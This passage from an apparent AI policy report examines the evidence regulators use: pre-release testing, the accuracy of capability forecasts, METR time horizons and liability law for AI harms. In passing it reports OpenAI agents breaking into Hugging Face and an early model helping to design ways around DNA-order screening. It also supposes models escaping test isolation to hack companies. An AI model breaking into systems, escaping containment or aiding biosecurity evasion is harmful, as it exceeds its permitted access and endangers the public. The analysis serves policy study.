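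Regulators cannot reduce both false alarms and missed dangers just by moving the trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 models could really help an attacker. An exam might flag all 10 and also 30 harmless models, so that only one flagged model in four is dangerous. A laboratory trial might flag 5 dangerous models and 1 harmless one. If a flag leads to a filter on a narrow set of questions, the exam is the better trigger, because 30 unnecessary filters do far less harm than missing one dangerous model. If a flag leads to a ban, the trial looks better because it would ban only 1 harmless model instead of 30, though it would miss 5 dangerous ones. It seems sensible to attach light safeguards to early evidence, such as exams, and to require later evidence, such as trials, for severe restrictions.

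Righetti argues that companies can reduce the number of legitimate questions a filter blocks by introducing it early and improving it with customers' complaints.

### Who holds the evidence

Developers see far more of a model than anyone else, because they have every version, including those without safeguards, and they decide when outsiders get access. SecureBio, for example, had one week with GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand and did not systematically test whether a determined user could break its safeguards.

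Access was better for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October and supplied a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio found no clear jump in biological capability, but an early version, with the separate classifiers off, rarely refused to help with designs that would evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. Testing before release can lead to corrections like this, but the public could read about this one only on 2 December, two weeks after the release.

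Government testers also depend on the developer's timetable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards against hacking worked. The public had to trust OpenAI's own tests. Government tests can be just as hard for outsiders to check, as with the classified American hacking benchmark and the disputed test of Anthropic's Fable 5.

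None of these arrangements leaves time for a trial like Active Site's. Righetti writes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new leading models came out while his trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether companies' quick tests of each model can still be trusted. The main obstacle is finding people to run them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but it also occupied four people for more than a year. He adds that this schedule suits only models that a company can still restrict after release, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download.

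Evidence about real misuse is the hardest for outsiders to get. In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily reported five cases in which trained scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (recounted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Only Anthropic could see their conversations, and Active Site's trial did not study trained scientists.

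## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Careful trials finish too late to inform a model's release, so a regulator who wants safeguards ready in time must rely partly on forecasts. Forecasters have published enough predictions with numbers and dates to check their accuracy, which depends heavily on what they were predicting. They have predicted AI test scores fairly well a year ahead but greatly underestimated scores several years ahead. They also expected AI to help novices in a real laboratory far more than it did.

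### Test scores

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in forecasting threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

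The forecasters were much too cautious about AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, superforecasters gave the result that models achieved a 9.3 per cent chance and experts 21.4 per cent. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

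Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck than one at odds of about 1 in 43, although the four aren't independent, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they actually removed. A regulator therefore couldn't have corrected the AI forecasts by assuming that every technology arrives sooner than people think.

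Individual forecasters did no better overall than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, but the results are still a reason for caution about expert panels.

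One-year forecasts have been more accurate. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, reports that most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts on five benchmarks.

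| Benchmark | Earlier best | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

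The forecast for FrontierMath was less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best score to 24 per cent when the AI Digest updated the figures it showed to respondents. But the forecasters came close on most of the benchmarks, and they overestimated some scores and underestimated others.

The forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, the only test of hacking. Of the few dozen who explained their answers, some had called the test hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny. This second group was predicting disclosure more than capability, and a law requiring companies to publish such results would have removed that source of error.

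### Danger ratings

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings of its own models in 2025. At the time OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the rating for hacking would rise from low to medium and a 65 per cent chance of the same change for models acting on their own. Both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also rose, from medium to high, though the median respondent had given that only a 30 per cent chance.

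Events with a 30 per cent chance happen nearly a third of the time, so this single result doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was bad because many respondents explained that they did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with basic training. But the respondents were forecasting a decision by OpenAI, which raised the rating as a precaution. They may have misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be as well as how capable its models were.

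In the fourth forecast, the median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that the rating for persuasion would rise to high. No one can score it, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. A law that relied on companies' own ratings would have the same weakness, because a company can redefine a category before anyone finds out whether its model belongs in it.

### Practical help for novices

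Active Site's laboratory trial is a rare chance to check forecasts of uplift. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would finish all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
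| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the 77 people with AI, or about 21, would succeed, but four did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn. But the samples were small, so the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

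AI models' test scores had risen faster than most people expected, and forecasters seem to have assumed that practical help would rise with them. Forecasters who start from an exam score have to guess how much of a model's skill a novice will be able to use in the lab.

Parry and colleagues then asked what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast of the success rate in the group with AI was 7 per cent for 2026 and 11 per cent for 2030. Half the respondents gave a figure between 6 and 7.5 per cent for 2026, a narrow range given that one extra success in a group of 77 moves the result by 1.3 percentage points. They probably relied too heavily on the result they had just seen. Newer models give better advice, so these forecasts could easily turn out as wrong as the earlier ones, in the opposite direction.

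### The risk of an epidemic

Regulators ultimately care about harm, and forecasts of harm are the hardest to check. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting exam.

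Most of the experts surveyed expected the capabilities they were asked about to arrive between 2030 and 2040. SecureBio then gave its exam to teams of virologists and found that o3 already matched the best team. The paper on the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late, and much of the error concerned models that existed or were about to exist, which nobody had yet compared with a team.

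Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the annual risk was now 1.5 per cent. But when Parry and colleagues asked respondents about 2028, after o3's result was public, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different respondents, and Parry and colleagues used a slightly different definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Even so, the comparison casts doubt on using conditional estimates as a trigger. People may say that a test score would alarm them, then decide once a model reaches it that the score meant less than they had thought.

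The laboratory trial changed opinions only a little. Of the 65 people who answered both of Parry and colleagues' surveys, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk after learning the results, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, respondents put the risk at 0.7 per cent. They apparently saw practical skill as one of several obstacles.

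It will take a long time to learn from events which estimate is right. If the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97 per cent. If it is 1.5 per cent a year, the chance is about 86 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore be only slightly more likely under the lower estimate, and would give a regulator almost no evidence about which estimate to believe.

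The forecasts of what safeguards would achieve are probably more useful. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with safeguards against jailbreaking and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These numbers are as hard to verify as the other forecasts, but a regulator does not need to know the size of the added risk to act on the judgement that these measures would remove most of it.

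### What METR's time horizon measures

Forecasts of when a capability will arrive need some measure of how fast AI is improving. The best known is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

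To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task and reads off the length at which the chance is one half. The curve has the form

odds of success = (H ÷ t)^k

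where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are even. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is always shorter. If k is 1, for example, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent horizon of two.

The term "time horizon" misleads many people. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take human professionals, and models usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are neater than real work. They can be scored automatically, and the professionals start without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do everything an experienced employee does in a day.

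In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the horizon would grow six- to sevenfold in a year.

Regulators can trust the trend in these figures more than the individual time horizons. The trend has held up well when others have recalculated it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter.

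Equal jumps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Someone who in 2024 projected the trend from short tasks to long ones was relying on a relationship between task length and difficulty that differed between the two.

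The largest problem is that METR has run short of hard tasks. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50 per cent horizons by as much as a quarter and had affected older models less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

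### Forecasts of the pace

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast on 14 January 2026 that was soon out of date. She predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she chose a higher figure because progress seemed to be speeding up. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the horizon would be no more than about 40 hours.

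In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was already much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6 having solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours.

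A panel of AI experts and superforecasters made a similar error a few weeks later. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 they predicted the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median prediction of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. Most of the growth the panel expected by December had therefore appeared before the survey closed. Anthropic had unveiled Mythos in April, so the panel had partly misjudged a model that already existed.

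The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that would take 17 months, and the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. Starting from the Mythos result and assuming a doubling every four months, it would do so in October 2026. The forecasters must have expected the trend to slow sharply, but it hasn't so far.

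METR's later tests fit the trend better than they fit the panel's forecasts. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities, but judged it a roughly on-trend advance. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers a computer can check. An estimate based on other benchmark scores, quoted by Ramez Naam, puts the best 80 per cent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, nearly eight times what the experts expected by the end of December.

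Some forecasters overestimated progress. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting 50 per cent horizons of eight hours by then. The longest were between two and three hours, and he began to expect slower progress. Six months later progress had sped up again.

Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific achievements, which she scored in August 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI systems had already achieved a perfect score at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem, which she had given about an 80 per cent chance. They were not close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given about a 20 per cent chance. Progress on video roughly matched her prediction. She judged that, overall, milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, although she had chosen tasks that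 were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was much bolder than any of these forecasts. In it, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had models scoring 85 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Most of the unquantified predictions were on schedule, including that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks.

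The 65 per cent figure depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75 per cent. The graders also found an error in the time horizons they had published. Progress was 66 per cent as fast as the mistaken graph showed, but 104 per cent as fast as their model actually implied.

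The scenario fared worst on how much AI would speed up AI research, partly because the project had since lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. By November, that assessment looked different. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. After examining Anthropic from the inside, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets this as putting progress several months ahead of the scenario.

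The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning closely. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Still, a regulator who had dropped the scenario early in the year because events were behind its schedule would have regretted it by the autumn.

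### Whether the trend describes real work

Naam (2026), a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the extrapolations are badly misleading even where the benchmark scores are right. He compares them with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own employees' work. By his calculation, the reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's real-world figure at the same success rate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

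METR has partly addressed this criticism. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

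The gap matters less for hacking than for biological threats. Hacking resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest, because an attacker learns at once whether a break-in worked. Growing a virus gives slow, ambiguous results, and the laboratory trial suggests that forecasts based on test scores will overestimate what AI can do there. A regulator could reasonably treat a steep trend on benchmarks as an early warning about hacking but ask for practical evidence in biology.

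### What a regulator could have used

Forecasts have been good enough to plan with when they looked about a year ahead and covered a quantity that someone was already measuring. The Cybench forecast was that models would go from 35 to 62 per cent on professional hacking problems within a year. That was 20 points too low, but an official who believed it would still have had reason to prepare for much better AI hackers well before Mythos appeared.

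Forecasts of dates have done much worse. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses came true after their deadlines. In 2023 it predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. Nobody did by the deadline, but spending later passed that amount. A statute that took effect on a forecast date would repeat these errors, whereas one that took effect when a measured trend came within some distance of a threshold would adjust as the trend changed.

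Suppose officials decide that models with an 80 per cent horizon of 40 hours, a working week, need new safeguards, and that the safeguards take a year to prepare. The horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so it must double about 3.7 times to reach 40 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach 40 hours in July 2028, and officials can start work in the summer of 2027. If it doubles every four months, it will get there in August 2027, and officials need to start in August 2026. Nobody can be sure which rate will hold, but the only drawback of starting early is that the year of preparation may turn out to be premature.

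None of this helps much in estimating the chance of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so it gives little guidance on whose long-run forecasts to trust. One reason is that the groups of forecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy from best to worst, which left little difference in skill to compare with their beliefs. Thirty-eight questions are also few for ranking forecasters.

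A deeper reason is that short-run questions don't test the beliefs that long-run forecasts depend on. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most work, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence about that than Lifland does. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI of that kind by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate predictions for 2025. Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on whether anyone would use a dangerous capability and whether defences would hold, and benchmark scores can't settle either question. Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, the middle half of estimates of the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The 15 respondents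 who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median estimate of 0.18 per cent, lower than the whole group's 0.3 per cent but well within that range.

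## How liability law treats foreseeable and unforeseen capabilities

When experts' estimates of a danger differ 200-fold, as they did for human-caused epidemics, a legislature that wants a rule must choose one figure for everyone. Under liability law, the company that creates the risk makes its own estimate. Courts order payment only after someone has been harmed, but the prospect of paying affects the company's decisions beforehand. If a developer thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 million of damage, and that a court would make it pay, its expected liability is $500,000, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk.

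Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, but under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

### The price of a precaution

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if

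B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the reduction in the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to test the hacking skills of an unreleased model. Isolating the test would cost $2 million and lower the chance that the model breaks out and does $300 million of damage from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution is worth 0.015 × $300 million = $4.5 million, which is more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the chance would fall only from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the precaution is worth $1.2 million, and a careful developer could skip it.

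The verdict therefore depends on the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. The accident itself is not supposed to count as proof that the estimate should have been high. But jurors are usually asked whether the developer took reasonable care, without being given a formula, which makes it hard to keep hindsight out of their decision.

A developer can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can fail to take reasonable care. AI developers that all ignore the same published warning would be in a similar position.

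### What makes a capability foreseeable

Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact accident. A developer's own tests are the most direct evidence of this. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, it stated in writing that the product might help a novice cause severe harm. If someone used the product in an attack, the victims' lawyers would cite that statement first, though OpenAI could cite the safeguards it added as proof of care. Evidence about how much AI helps novices could support either side. In a case about a novice who used a 2025 model, the victims would cite the model's score on the virology exam, and the developer would cite the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better overall.

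How a company tested its AI can matter as much as what it found. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit by a man who says ChatGPT nearly led to his death, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Both claims are allegations, but they explain why state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August, soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) asks the company to preserve all its records of the intrusion.

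Plaintiffs also use executives' predictions. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office quotes a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity in pursuit of some other goal. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers in November, cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such remarks are much weaker evidence of foreseeability than a test. Altman's warning about extinction doesn't make it foreseeable that a chatbot will encourage a suicidal user, and Amodei's figure doesn't concern any particular model. The remarks mostly hurt a defendant that later tells a jury nobody could have imagined the danger.

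All this gives developers a reason to look less closely and write less down, the problem that Casper and colleagues raised. Negligence law partly addresses this by holding a company responsible for what it should have known as well as what it knew. A developer that didn't test for hacking skills when any careful developer would have can't use its ignorance as a defense. But the victim has to prove what the missing test would have found. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make repairs. No similar general rule protects tests that a company ran before the accident.

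Developers can also argue that the criminal who misused their model, not the model, caused the harm. This argument is weaker when the crime was foreseeable, and it fails when no criminal was involved, as with Hugging Face.

### Dangers that nobody could have known

Under strict liability, a company that demolishes a building with explosives pays for the neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it worked. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, limits the category to uncommon activities that create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is certainly uncommon. Forecasters disagree about whether its risk is highly significant, so a court would have to judge a projection before it could apply the rule.

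Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a badly assembled product, however careful it was. For faulty designs and missing warnings, most American courts ask which risks were foreseeable. New Jersey's supreme court went further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), ruling that asbestos companies could not defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the product. It thought the companies could spread the cost better than the victims, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. Two years later the court limited the ruling to similar cases.

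The defence that New Jersey rejected is known in Europe as the development risk defence. It excuses a producer when the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Its supporters argue that a company can't guard against something undiscoverable, so liability would only raise the price of insurance and discourage new products. This argument is weaker for AI, because a capability that a developer missed may still have been discoverable. Developers decide how much to spend on looking for dangerous capabilities, and users sometimes find ones that the developers missed.

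### The European directive

The European Union will apply a revised version of the defence to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Victims must show that the product was less safe than people have a right to expect and that this defect caused the damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

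A manufacturer is not liable if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the earlier Product Liability Directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible at the time, even when the company and its industry did not know it.

The revision matters most for products that can be updated after release. The 1985 law measured knowledge at the moment a manufacturer put the product into circulation. The new directive also counts knowledge that becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, and being able to supply software updates is a form of control. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027, and in June researchers publish a new way of prompting it that produces dangerous medical instructions. The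 company could invoke the defence for an injury in March but probably not for one in September, because by then the defect was discoverable and the company could have fixed it. The new directive also makes manufacturers liable for a defect that results from an update, or from failing to provide an update needed for safety.

This suits AI better than a rule that fixes a company's duties at release, because many capabilities are discovered afterwards. Developers that publish their weights are a harder case, because they can offer a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Courts will have to decide how much control that amounts to. Member states may keep existing national rules that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

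The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a company's losses, so a business in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis. It also doesn't settle whether a model that helps a criminal counts as "defective" if the criminal's victims sue. A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue AI companies for negligence, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

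### When liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out when lawsuits control a risk better than rules made in advance. He compared the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Companies usually know their products better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation because the threat of a lawsuit makes companies use that knowledge. This is mostly true of AI developers. But Shavell noted that a regulator may know more when understanding the danger takes special expertise or expensive research. SecureBio, not an AI developer, wrote the exam showing that models could outperform virologists, and government agencies with classified knowledge of weapons may be able to test for things that companies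 can't. Liability also costs less to run, because courts spend time only on cases in which something went wrong.

A company can lose no more than it has, so liability gives it little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 0.1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $20 million. It would lose money by spending $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected harm worth ten times its cost. Insurance could help if an insurer with more money than the developer required the safeguard as a condition of cover. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic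 AI incident.

Victims may also be unable to sue or collect damages. They may not know that an attacker used AI, or which company's model it was, and a developer overseas may ignore the judgment. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI itself took days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A large enough disaster might leave no working court to hear claims.

By Shavell's criteria, liability works fairly well when chatbots harm individual users, because the companies are rich, the conversations leave a record, and grieving families know whom to sue. It works badly for a pandemic that starts with a model's advice, which is a reason to control that risk through licensing or other rules made in advance. Shavell thought society should generally use both liability and regulation. He argued that a company that obeys a regulation should still be open to lawsuits, because regulators will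 miss some precautions that the company knows about.

### Pricing the disaster through the near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts could make liability cover even harms too large for any company to pay for. Since nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters, he proposes that courts charge developers for the risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that can be compensated. They would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer took.

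In a hypothetical case, a developer deploys an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an uninsurable $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million. The same flaw is likely to cause four smaller accidents that end in court. If each judgment includes $25 million in punitive damages, the developer expects to pay the full $100 million, so it has a reason to fix the flaw before the first accident.

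Weil would assign more of the sum to lawsuits in which the precautions needed to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. An agent that escapes a test and hacks a company is a good candidate, because the same failure of control could be much worse in a stronger model, whereas a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine is a poor one. Weil also wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that plaintiffs needn't prove negligence, and he wants legislators to require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities.

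Weil would award punitive damages without malice, recklessness or anything close to it, which American states generally require. A legislature could change that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be lawful. If the victim in the example had lost $1 million, the award would be 25 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Charging a company for a risk to all of humanity comes close to that, even if the purpose is to deter rather than punish.

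The jury would also need to estimate the probability of the disaster. If jurors differed as much as the middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents, one jury might award $1 million and another $200 million. Weil's supporters can correctly reply that a regulator who sets safety rules needs the same estimate, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to examine. But a regulator can make one estimate for an entire industry and revise it, while a series of juries would produce figures that companies can't plan around.

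The proposal depends on smaller accidents coming first. If a model does nothing harmful until it causes a disaster, courts have no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk, although a developer that expected such awards would still have some reason to be careful. The proposal could also deter too much, because developers collect only part of the value of a new medicine or a cheaper service. If they paid for all the expected harm, they would sometimes abandon projects that benefit society overall. None of these objections defeats the idea for accidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, where the link to a worse failure is plain.

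### Suits over harm that has happened

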